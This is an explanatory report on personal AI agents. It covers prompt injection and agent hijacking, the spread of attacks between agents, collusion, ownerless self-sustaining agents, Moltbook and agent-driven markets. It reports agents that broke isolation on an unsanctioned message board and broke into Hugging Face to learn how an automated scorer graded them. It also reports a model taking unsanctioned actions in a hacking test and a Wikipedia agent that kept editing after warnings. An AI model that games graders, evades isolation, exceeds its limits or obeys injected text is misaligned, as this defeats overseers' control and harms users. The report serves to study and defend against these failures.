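The results so far give some reason to expect cheap and widespread protection. A warden only has to notice the pressure and get its user to pause, not win the argument, and even weak models did this well. Gemma 3 4B, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, offered one of the two best trade-offs between stopping adversaries and leaving honest agents alone. The final simulations cost about $700, or roughly 4 cents per conversation, including the models that played the other roles. If one good warden can protect millions of people, a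 public body or a charity could pay for it.

A warden has to read the user's conversations, so running it on her own device would also help with privacy. Jenkins and colleagues warn that others could repurpose monitoring meant to protect people, and ask who would oversee it.

But these experiments gave attackers little chance to adapt. The adversaries in *LLM Wardens* couldn't see the warden's notes and weren't trained against it. A real seller could download a popular warden and test thousands of sales pitches until one got past it. The warden might still help if the pitches that got past it contained fewer lies and less false urgency.

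But a seller could switch to leaving out information, which a warden can't detect from the conversation alone. If a shopping agent never mentions the $430 washing machine, its messages may contain nothing suspicious. The warden would have to search the shops itself, which costs more than reading a chat. Wealthier users could then pay for thorough checks, while everyone else would have a warden that sellers had already learned to evade.

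An experiment could help decide between these views by letting the adversary practise against each warden for many rounds before it talks to people. If cheap wardens still prevented most of the manipulation, everyone might be able to afford protection. If the only wardens that still worked were those as capable as the adversary, or those that did their own research, protection would depend much more on money.

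A field trial would also need to show that the benefit lasts. A bank could randomly offer thousands of customers a free warden, an expensive warden or none for a year, then compare how much they lost to fraud and how many legitimate payments they abandoned. It should also record how many people switched the warden off, because those who get the most false alarms may do so first.

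## How are agents hijacked, and how can failures spread between them?

A dishonest seller may try to hijack a shopping agent instead of persuading it. The usual method is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent will read. The best-defended agents became much harder to hijack during 2026, but no developer has ruled out hijacking, and a hijacked agent might pass the attack to other agents. Agents can also do damage together without being hijacked.

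### Why prompt injection persists

A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and any web page it opens as one sequence of text, so it can mistake text on the page for instructions. Databases once had a similar weakness, because an attacker could type a command into a web form and the database would run it. Programmers largely solved this by sending commands and data separately. Nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate them inside a language model. A developer can label a web page as untrusted, but the label is also text, and training only makes the model more likely to heed it.

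Agents can't ignore every instruction on a page, because many are legitimate. The woman's agent should comply if a clinic's booking form asks for an insurance number without dashes, but refuse if the form asks for her bank password. The model has to judge which instructions fit her request, and an attacker can keep changing the wording until the model judges wrongly. Anthropic points out that any page, advertisement or embedded document can carry an attack on a browser agent, and that a hijacked agent can fill in forms or download files for the attacker.

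The damage a hijacked agent can do depends on what it can access. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison warned against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Suppose a stranger emails the woman's agent and gets it to reply with her bank statements. The theft works only if the agent can open the statements, read the stranger's email and send a reply, so removing any one of these abilities would prevent it. But her agent needed the same combination to book the physiotherapist, because it had to read her calendar and the clinic's messages, then write back.

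Under a rule called the same-origin policy, browsers normally stop one website from reading a user's data on another. An agent that works across several sites can undo this protection. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven agentic browsers. In four of them, an attacker could use an injection on one page to read data from other sites through the agent.

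### How often attacks succeed

In August 2025, 23.6% of 123 test attacks succeeded against Anthropic's browser agent when it worked autonomously without extra defences (Willison, 2025). Attack success rates published in 2026 range from zero to more than half, partly because the tests differ so much.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing. The *INFUSE* (2026) benchmark measured attacks on undefended agents. The security company Gray Swan runs a recurring contest in which attackers try to steal or destroy data, take over systems or trigger payments, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The figures for Claude Opus come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, as reported by VentureBeat and The Decoder.

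| Test | System | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Public contest, per attempt | 13 models, now out of date | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Benchmark of undefended agents, per run | Models from several makers, some small or old | 19.6% on average |
| Control of a screen, one attempt, no safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% |
| Control of a screen, within 200 attempts, with safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% |
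| Gray Swan's test, within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| 129 browser scenarios | Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software | 0% |

Attackers succeed much more often when they can keep trying. Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If every attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%, so some tasks must have been far harder to attack than others. The setting also matters, since the same model withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

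Agents seem to have become harder to hijack since then. On Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and in Anthropic's tests of agent safety, Opus 5 improved most against prompt injection. The perfect browser score is less conclusive, because a true rate of about 2% could still produce zero successes in 129 scenarios. Even a tiny rate matters if an attack reaches enough agents. If a million agents visited a page with hidden text that worked on 0.1% of them, it would hijack 1,000. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

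The *INFUSE* average is probably a better guide to cheap or home-made agents that have no extra defences. Attacks in that benchmark also interfered with the user's task. GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of its tasks without an attack and 62.6% under attack.

There are few reports of damage from prompt injection outside tests. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, a nonprofit security group, still ranks it first among risks to language-model applications. Sceptics can reasonably point to this mismatch, but criminals may have had easier targets so far, and a victim whose agent leaks a document may never find out. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are now developing injection tools aimed at agents.

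### Defences

Developers combine several defences because each one misses some attacks. They train models to recognize injections, scan incoming text with separate software, and pay experts to attack their agents. Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to distinguish outside text from instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

Training agents on more attacks doesn't always protect them better. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which it left them easier to hijack. A large collection may contain mostly variations of one attack, so an agent can learn to recognize that attack and still fall for others.

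A different approach is to limit what injections can do when they succeed. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues describe a system in which one model plans the task from the user's request alone, while a second reads untrusted pages but can't use tools. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks forbidden uses, such as sending a bank statement to an address found in a stranger's email. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

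That drawback is minor for a bank transfer, though perhaps not for restaurant research. The design also can't protect the user from false information on a page, such as the wrong width for a washing machine. The single-use card described earlier would limit the loss from false information or a hijacking.

### When an attack spreads

If each compromised agent reaches *k* other agents and compromises each with probability *p*, it compromises *kp* others on average. When *kp* is greater than 1, each round of compromises tends to be larger than the last, and when it is less than 1, the outbreak dies out. The table assumes that the outbreak starts with one agent and that *k* is 20.

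| *p* | *kp* | Average new cases in round 10 | Average total after round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 2 | 1,024 | 2,047 |

A modest improvement in defences can therefore stop an outbreak altogether. If *k* is 20, *p* only has to fall below 5%. Even if *p* were 10%, about 18% of outbreaks would die out early by chance.

The public contest's success rates would give a *kp* between 0.1 and 1.7, but they are poor estimates of *p*. The true *p* could be lower, because to spread, an attack must make each agent pass it on as well as obey it, which is harder. It could also be higher, because an agent might trust a message from another agent it has dealt with before more than it trusts an unfamiliar web page. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) showed in a closed test network that an attack can pass from agent to agent without further help from the attacker, and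 that isolating agents from the rest of the computer stopped it.

The simple model also assumes that all agents have equally many contacts. Suppose instead that 90% of agents have 10 contacts and 10% have 110, such as the booking agents of popular shops. The average is still 20, but a spreading attack reaches well-connected agents more often, so the agents it reaches have about 65 contacts on average. Each compromised agent would then compromise about 2.6 others, even with *p* at 4%. Protecting the agents with the most contacts first would therefore limit the spread most.

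The speed of the response also matters, because an agent that contacts 20 others a day reaches 140 if it stays compromised for a week. A company can disconnect every agent in its own network, but nobody can do that in an open one. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an Australian government-funded report, argue that each organization has less power over controls as its agents start dealing with outsiders. Stopping an outbreak would take collective action, and a later section covers the bodies that might organize it.

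### Failures without an attacker

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond, Alan Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways groups of agents can fail. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents want the same result but take incompatible actions. *Conflict* occurs when their goals partly clash and they miss a compromise that would leave them all better off. *Collusion* occurs when agents cooperate in ways that harm others.

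In their own experiment on miscoordination, language models trained on different countries' driving customs had to make way for an emergency vehicle. They failed to coordinate much more often than models without that training. Personal agents could make similar mistakes. Two parents' agents might each cancel a work meeting so that both parents are free to collect the same child, or each might leave the pickup to the other parent.

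Giorgio Piatti, Zhijing Jin and colleagues (2024) studied conflict between agents in *Cooperate or Collapse*. They had agents share a natural resource in three simulations, one of which was about fishing in a lake. The resource could recover each month if the agents held back, but most models overused it. Across the three simulations, even the best model avoided a collapse in fewer than 54% of runs. Those models are now old, but the incentive to take too much will remain wherever agents compete for something scarce, such as a clinic's appointments. An agent that books three appointments and later cancels two helps its own user but makes it harder for everyone else to get one.

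Collusion has the best evidence from real markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had apparently adopted the software. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how the stations set prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, found that agents built on GPT-4 also settled on high prices in a simulated market, although nobody had told them to collude.

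Agents can also work together against their developer's wishes. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how an automated scorer graded their tasks. METR had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse much of the record.

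The incident matters for open networks because the agents found one another without any approved channel, divided up the work and achieved things that none could have done alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. But these were test agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, not consumer products, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. It is unclear whether agents running ordinary errands would cooperate this way.

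### Many agents, few models

Agents that never communicate can still fail at the same time if they run on the same model. Suppose 1,000 people's agents each have a 1% chance of misreading a bank's new payment form. If their errors are independent, about ten agents fail, and there is almost no chance that more than 30 do. If they all run on one model and always make the same errors, there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average number of failures is ten in both cases, but a bank that can easily help ten customers may not be able to help 1,000 at once.

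Using different companies' models helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In the public hijacking contest, some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several families.

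Failures can then spread through agents that depend on one another. Jenkins and colleagues want developers to study such cascades, including those that start with a simple configuration mistake, before releasing an agent. If a popular calendar agent reads every date in the American order, a clinic's agent may book the wrong day and an insurer's agent may reject the claim, even though both did their own jobs correctly.

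When many agents run on the same model, defenders can protect them all with one update, but a bad update can spread just as fast. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks, though no attacker or AI agent was involved.

### Routes to catastrophe

Researchers have proposed several ways failures among agents could become catastrophic. Each involves some events that have happened and others that nobody has observed.

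| Route | Observed | Tested or simulated | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments or services fail at once | Mass software outages and fast bank runs, without AI agents | Attacks that work on several models and spread between agents | Personal agents bring down a payment system or bank |
| Agents sustain themselves | Agents that hold cryptocurrency or earn small sums | Agents that complete freelance projects | An agent pays its own costs, copies itself and adapts without an owner |
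| People gradually lose control | People approve fewer of an agent's steps as they gain experience | Agents that exceed their instructions during tests | Institutions stop responding to what people want |

**Payments and services.** The simplest way for agents to disable a service is to flood it with requests. If a fault made ten million agents retry a failed payment every ten seconds, they would send a million requests a second, while Visa has put its network's capacity at more than 65,000 messages a second. Agents could also cause a bank run. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day in March 2023, and agents with permission to move savings could react to a rumour even faster, especially if they all ran on one model that treated the rumour as true.

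There are good reasons to doubt that such a failure is close: payment companies already limit repeated requests, deposit insurance gives most savers little reason to rush to withdraw their money, and few people let agents move money unsupervised. The last reason would weaken if people came to trust agents with their savings, so banks would be wise to test their limits against many agents suddenly acting the same way before then.

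**Agents without an owner.** Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent as one that can work without supervision, earn and spend enough to keep running, move or copy itself between computers, and adapt when conditions change. They describe four levels. At the first, a person pays the agent's costs and can easily shut it down. At the second, the agent's expected income *E*[*R*] covers its operating costs *C*:

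*E*[*R*] ≥ *C*

The agent still depends on one host, which can switch it off. At the third level, it survives by creating copies faster than others can remove them. At the fourth, it can also change its own methods and code. No agent has fully reached that level.

Some agents already manage or earn money. Truth Terminal, a chatbot, manages a cryptocurrency wallet, and one builder reported that an agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. At $1 an hour, a low cost that one developer reports for some setups, running an agent constantly costs $168 a week. That would leave little of the $200 for anything else, and the income might vanish if the blogging platform changed its rules.

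Earning money is less of an obstacle for agents now than when Qu and colleagues wrote. They cite the Remote Labor Index, in which the best agent initially completed 2.5% of real freelance projects to a professional standard. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2. But a freelancer also has to find clients, settle disputes and get paid, and the score doesn't subtract the cost of running the agent.

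Qu and colleagues consider the objections that developers may prefer agents they can control and that cloud companies, platforms and governments can shut down the rest. They reply that some people would release an agent they can't control, as an experiment or out of malice, and that it could spread across providers and countries. They conclude that central control would affect how common these agents are but not whether they exist, and add that even a few could matter, as early malware did.

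That last step is the least convincing. The harm from agents that spend most of their income on avoiding removal depends mostly on how many there are, since a few would be a nuisance but millions could be a disaster. Their number depends largely on whether providers can identify and remove copies faster than new ones appear.

**Gradual loss of control.** In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI replaces more and more of that participation, institutions could gradually stop serving people's interests, even if no AI seizes power. Personal agents could contribute to this. Someone might let an agent handle her shopping, then her insurance, then her choice of news, with a good reason each time.

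Oversight may also become a formality. Jenkins and colleagues argue that a person can oversee an agent only if she understands what is happening and has the power, authority and procedures to intervene. She may see only the final result of a long chain of steps, or the agent may act faster than she can review its actions.

Tests have shown more abrupt failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's general releases were off. The result is evidence that an agent can exceed its limits without an attacker, but not much evidence about whether society would lose control of agents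 in general.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people and organizations to remain in control, partly because adoption takes time and businesses have strong reasons to avoid systems they can't control. Delegating a task doesn't by itself mean losing control. People have long relied on accountants and travel agents, and they can dismiss an agent that serves them badly.

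The right to dismiss an agent is worth much less if daily life requires one. If a clinic took bookings only from agents, patients could switch agents but could not book without one. A city could measure this dependence by asking some residents each year to try to see a doctor, open a bank account and appeal a fine without an agent, and recording how many succeed.

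## What would widespread use do to markets, inequality and life online?

An agent that finds a cheaper electricity tariff lowers one household's bill. If most households had such an agent, suppliers would have to set prices differently, even for people who had never used one. Queues, complaints departments and online forums would change too, because their designers assumed that asking for something takes effort.

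### Cheaper errands, different markets

Economists call the effort of using a market *transaction costs*. They include finding sellers, comparing offers, bargaining, and making sure the other side keeps its word. Suppose a cheaper electricity tariff would save the woman with the washing machine $40 a year, but finding it and switching would take $60 worth of her time. She is better off keeping her current tariff. If an agent cuts the cost to $5, she gains $35 by switching.

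Easier switching also limits what her supplier can charge. If switching is $60 worth of trouble for all its customers, the supplier can charge up to $60 more than a rival without losing them. Once that trouble falls to $5, it can charge only $5 more. Customers who never switch could then pay less too, unless the supplier can identify them and keep charging them the old price.

In *The Agentic Economy* (2026), David Rothschild, Markus Mobius and colleagues at Microsoft Research concentrate on the effort it takes buyers and sellers to communicate. Someone may stay with a mediocre tax preparer because she would have to explain her finances again to a new one. If her agent could explain them to any preparer's service agent, she could switch easily. Companies such as Expedia and OpenTable earn fees partly by giving buyers and sellers a standard way to deal with each other, and they would lose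 some of that role. They could still vet sellers, settle disputes and offer insurance.

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to hurt businesses that profit from customers' mistakes, such as phone companies whose customers pick contracts that don't fit their usage. Agents could also haggle for longer than people would. An agent could start negotiating a summer rental a year and a half ahead and keep many conversations going at once. One of the five authors worked at Amazon when they wrote the chapter, though they state that the views are their own.

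They also think agents could make better matching methods practical. In the deferred acceptance algorithm, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, each job seeker applies to her first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps its favourite applicants and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. This repeats until no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply. At the end, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. But the method needs everyone to rank their options, and few people would rank 500 jobs. An agent could draft the ranking from a few paragraphs about what its user wants.

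### Bargaining over noise, fumes and buildings

Seb Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* in a personal capacity. The essay builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were easy, a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict without a regulator. Bargaining with many neighbours has always taken too much effort, but Krier thinks agents could make it practical.

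In one example, a delivery truck's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma. The residents' agents quote a fee for diesel fumes, and the truck's agent compares it with the cost of a detour. If the fee is $3 and the detour costs $2, the truck takes the detour. In another, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition within moments and name a price for accepting a factory's emissions. Krier would keep courts to enforce these deals, and would also keep laws against things that no payment should permit, such as making a dangerous pathogen.

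Somebody still has to decide whether the truck starts with a right to pass or the residents start with a right to clean air. Krier accepts that this choice affects who ends up richer, and that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash. Krier would leave the choice to existing law and democratic politics.

People can also hold out for more money. Suppose a developer would pay up to $50,000 to each of three homeowners, who would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000. Krier suggests that they privately tell a bargaining club their minimum and all receive the same price, to keep anyone from raising their payment by exaggerating. But if all three must agree, the third owner's stated minimum sets the price. If she claims $45,000 instead of $30,000, she gets $15,000 more. If she claims $55,000, the deal collapses, though everyone could have gained from it. Krier proposes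 taxing people on the price they claim, which would make exaggeration expensive but also charge honest people for valuing their homes highly.

Faster agents don't remove this problem, because it comes from people keeping their true price to themselves. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both the buyer and the seller keep their true price private, no voluntary bargaining procedure without an outside subsidy can in general guarantee that every worthwhile deal gets made.

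### Where the savings could go

The electricity example shows how easily other parties could take back what an agent saves.

| Situation | Saving on the tariff | Cost of switching | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman does everything herself | $40 | $60 | –$20 |
| Her agent does it | $40 | $5 | $35 |
| The old supplier also requires a long phone call from her | $40 | $45 | –$5 |
| The agent's provider charges the new supplier $30, which it adds to her bill | $10 | $5 | $5 |

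The phone call is one way for sellers to adapt. They can also split a price into confusing parts or write product descriptions that appeal to agents. Price differences between shops survived the internet, although economists once expected easy comparison to eliminate them. Shahidi and colleagues point out that easier search can even raise prices when products differ, because buyers who find exactly what they want are less willing to settle for a cheaper alternative.

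In the last row, the woman still switches, but the company that controls her agent gets most of the benefit. Rothschild and colleagues describe two possible futures, without predicting which will happen. One is an open network, or "web of agents". In the other, made up of "walled gardens", a few companies supply free agents and restrict whom those agents may deal with, much as app stores do now. The owner of a walled garden could screen out frauds and compensate users for mistakes, but could also charge businesses heavily for access to customers.

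Personalised prices are harder to assess. An agent that tells suppliers when its user runs her heating can get her a tariff that suits her. If it also reveals that she would pay $30 more, the supplier may charge her the extra $30. The agent could withhold that fact, but the supplier might work it out from the agent's other answers.

Agents can also cause congestion. Imagine 1,000 job seekers and 500 openings. If everyone writes ten careful applications, each employer receives 20 on average. If everyone's agent applies everywhere, each employer receives 1,000. The number of jobs stays the same, and employers can no longer tell from an application that someone particularly wants the job. A commenter on Krier's essay raised the same objection, that some frictions are useful because overcoming them shows what people want or can do, but added that AI interviewers might help employers cope. Shahidi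 and colleagues expect platforms to bring back some friction on purpose, for example by charging a small fee per post.

Most of this is still theory. Experiments such as *Magentic Marketplace* have simulated markets full of agents, but nobody has measured prices in a real consumer market where most buyers use agents.

### Help for everyone, or an advantage for the rich?

Rich people already have lawyers, brokers and personal assistants to act for them. Pattison and colleagues argue that AI agents could give ordinary users similar help, for example by challenging an unfair charge or organising a joint complaint with other customers. Most people buy a home only a few times in their lives and face professionals who deal in property every day, so they would benefit most from an agent that drew on millions of past sales.

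The opposing claim is that people with better agents will win at everyone else's expense. In Project Deal, people with the weaker model got worse prices and didn't notice. Shahidi and colleagues think an agent's price could rise with the computing power it uses, which would let people buy a better negotiator for a bigger deal. A commenter on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published Krier's essay, worries that agents may differ in intelligence more than people do, and that constant bargaining would then favour whoever could afford the best agent.

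Both claims can be true, because they fit different tasks. An agent that finds a $40 saving on electricity is worth about the same to its user whichever agent her neighbour has. But an agent's value for booking medical appointments depends on how fast other patients' agents are. Suppose a clinic releases ten appointments at 8 a.m. and 100 patients want one. If 20 of them have agents that book within a second, all ten will go to people in that group. The other 80 would still get none if they were given free agents that take two seconds.

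To reduce inequality, Krier proposes a guaranteed basic agent, which governments or charities would pay for, as they do for public defenders. People could receive vouchers, like those Sweden uses for schools, with generous support for health, education and legal matters and none for parking disputes. Or everyone could receive an allowance of computing power to use as they liked. Krier expects the cost to fall towards zero as the technology becomes cheaper.

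A basic agent would help most with tasks where having any agent matters more than having the best one, such as appealing a denied insurance claim. It would need to be good at finding out what its user wants, since people's instructions explained much of the difference in results in the Camry experiment. A short interview like the one in Project Deal might help people who find it hard to write instructions. The comparison with public defenders is also a warning, because many in the US have too many cases to give each client much time.

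When something is scarce, the rules for allocating it matter more than the agents trying to get it. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) suggest caps and priority queues if the agents of well-resourced users keep taking all the appointments. A clinic could also accept requests until noon and then draw lots or sort them by medical need, so that a fast agent would have no advantage over a slow one or a phone call.

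### Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook, a forum for OpenClaw agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, its agents seemed to have founded a religion about crustaceans, invented a private language and declared humanity obsolete. People around the world shared screenshots as evidence of how AI agents behave when they interact without humans.

Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tested how much of this came from the agents. The study covered 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over 14 days. OpenClaw's timer usually wakes an agent every four hours or more, so an agent that runs by itself should post at regular intervals. An owner who tells it to post right now breaks the pattern. For each of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation:

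*CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap*

Gaps of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 hours give a value of about 0.1. Gaps of ten minutes, 20 minutes and 23.5 hours give about 1.4. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. None of six viral phenomena started with a clearly autonomous agent. Four started with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, one came from the site's design, and one was unclear.

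A security failure allowed a partial check because it took the site offline for about 44 hours, and every owner then had to reconnect their agent by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the idea that agents with irregular timing have attentive owners. But an attentive owner doesn't necessarily dictate the posts, and an agent may post irregularly because its owner closes the laptop at night. Li found no link between irregular timing and promotional content or other wording that might suggest human direction. The percentages are therefore rough, though the finding about the viral posts seems more reliable because journalists and other researchers also traced several of them to people.

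Even the "autonomous" agents followed files in which their owners had described the agents' personality, beliefs and posting habits. According to a security company that Li cites, about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have.

The agents didn't converse much either. In Li's data, 93.8% of comments answered the original post rather than another comment. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) mapped who replied to whom in a snapshot of 122,438 posts from about five days after launch. It found that a few agents attracted much of the attention and that agents rarely returned one another's comments. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) found that Moltbook's communities were more alike in content than Reddit's and its exchanges more one-sided.

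Reading posts there was also risky for agents. For *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) had a language model classify 228,684 posts from the first 17 days. The model judged 18.3% of them harmful, but most of those were in a "manipulative" category that the company admits may be too broad. The firmer figure is the 1.5%, or 3,378 posts, that the model labelled malicious and a security expert then reviewed. These included attempts to steal passwords and to get agents to install untrusted skills. One spam campaign reached about 5,000 posts in a minute.

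Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which covers 78 days, shows no visible change in activity around that date.

Lee and colleagues argue that no true society of agents exists yet. They think one would need many agents with their own objectives, real autonomy, shared rules and lasting relationships with one another. Moltbook had many agents, but they had little autonomy and few lasting relationships, so it is better evidence of what people do with thousands of cheap accounts than of how agents behave on their own.

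### An agent on Wikipedia

In early March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist was writing and editing Wikipedia articles, mostly about AI safety and forecasting. On 6 March, volunteers who check new articles flagged its writing as AI-generated. The account then disclosed that it was an agent built with Claude and OpenClaw, and an editor blocked it, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*.

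A few days later, the editor asked on the account's talk page what it had been for. The agent answered at length and named a person as its operator. Another editor then posted a string of characters meant to make Claude stop responding. The agent replied with a formal complaint that accused the editor of harassment and of using a slur, "clanker". After administrators took away its access to the talk page, it wrote about the dispute on its own blog and on Moltbook. "The talk page is silent now. I can't reply," it wrote, as 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports.

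Sources disagree about whether the stop string worked. The Wikipedian reports that editors used it twice, and that it stopped the agent the first time but not the second, after the operator had changed the agent's code. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026) reports only that it didn't work. The operator, a technology executive, said he had sent the agent to Wikipedia because he thought important topics were missing. The agent chose the articles and edited them without his approval. He also said he "might have suggested" the blog posts that headlines presented as the work of an angry machine.

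The damage to the encyclopedia was small, but the episode took up many hours of volunteers' time. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, which ignored warnings and hid behind home internet connections. By then they had spent a month debating how to protect the site. One editor pointed out that it made no practical difference whether an account was an agent or a person pretending to be one.

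On 20 March, Wikipedia adopted a stricter guideline that bans AI-generated text in existing articles as well as new ones, with exceptions for copyediting one's own writing and for translation. The old guideline only prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch. More than 40 editors discussed the change and the great majority supported it, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day," said Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline. The guideline gives volunteers a clear reason to remove an agent's work, but it doesn't help them notice a careful agent that never identifies itself.

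### When writing is cheaper than reading

Wikipedia's problem is a general one, because an agent can write a page in seconds while a volunteer may need an hour to check its sources. Wikipedia had already let administrators delete some AI-generated articles without the usual discussion. One editor explained in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* that bogus content is a problem if nobody can delete it as quickly as others generate it. Open-source software projects face the same imbalance. According to Ubuntu Server Gazette's *Our AI policy for documentation*, every hour spent reasoning with a badly behaved agent takes time away from human contributors' work.

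Public offices can't simply delete what they receive. The researcher Chris Schmitz calls their version of the problem "agentic flooding" and has collected 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions. In most of them, numbers were roughly flat until 2022 and then rose faster and faster as AI tools spread. Complaints to the UK's Housing Ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, and complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau grew fivefold, according to Dmytro Syzov (2026) in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA.

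Schmitz doesn't claim that AI caused the increases. The rise in the Housing Ombudsman's figures has at least one other likely cause. In November 2022, a coroner ruled that mould in a rented flat had killed a two-year-old boy, Awaab Ishak, and the case made many tenants aware that they could complain. Transport for London received a record 4,769 information requests in 2025–26, but that was only 5% above its previous peak.

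The length of complaints may be a bigger burden than their number. Lawyers for English councils told *The Guardian* that most complaints had become ten times as long, and the longest they knew of ran to about 200 pages, according to the Chinese outlet iFeng (2026). Some cite foreign court cases that don't apply in Britain, but staff still have to look for the real grievance. Syzov reported in November that, according to a caseworker in one MP's office, half of the office's emails now involve AI in some way. Most of these messages probably come from people using chatbots, who still have to read each reply and decide whether to answer it. An agent could do both for them indefinitely.

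But the effort that complaining used to take also deterred people with good cases. Very few patients appeal denied insurance claims, for example, although many appeals succeed. Some of the new complaints surely come from people who were always entitled to help but never had the time or confidence to ask. A fee would deter them as well as the spammers, and the poorest most of all.

Some British offices have therefore set word limits or introduced fixed forms, which make each complaint quicker to read without stopping anyone from sending one. Wiltshire Council is considering AI that summarises long emails and drafts first replies. If complainants and councils both use AI, a tenant's program will expand two sentences about a broken boiler into ten pages, which the council's program will then summarise. A form asking for a two-sentence description would be cheaper and less likely to lose details.

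### Time, skill and chance

The most obvious benefit of an agent is that it saves time. Shahidi and colleagues argue that people want agents to spare them tedious tasks, such as compiling a price list for gas grills, rather than for their own sake. But in slides for the same chapter, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) mention a counterexample, the novelist Kurt Vonnegut, who liked going out to buy a single envelope because of the people he met on the way.

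Some evidence supports his view of such encounters. In *Is Efficiency Overrated?* (2014), Gillian Sandstrom and Elizabeth Dunn asked some Starbucks customers to chat with the barista and others to be as efficient as possible. Those who chatted left in a better mood and felt a stronger sense of belonging. An agent that orders coffee ahead removes that conversation, but by avoiding the queue it also saves its user five minutes, which she could spend with a friend. Whether agents make people lonelier depends on how people use the time they save, and nobody seems to have measured that yet.

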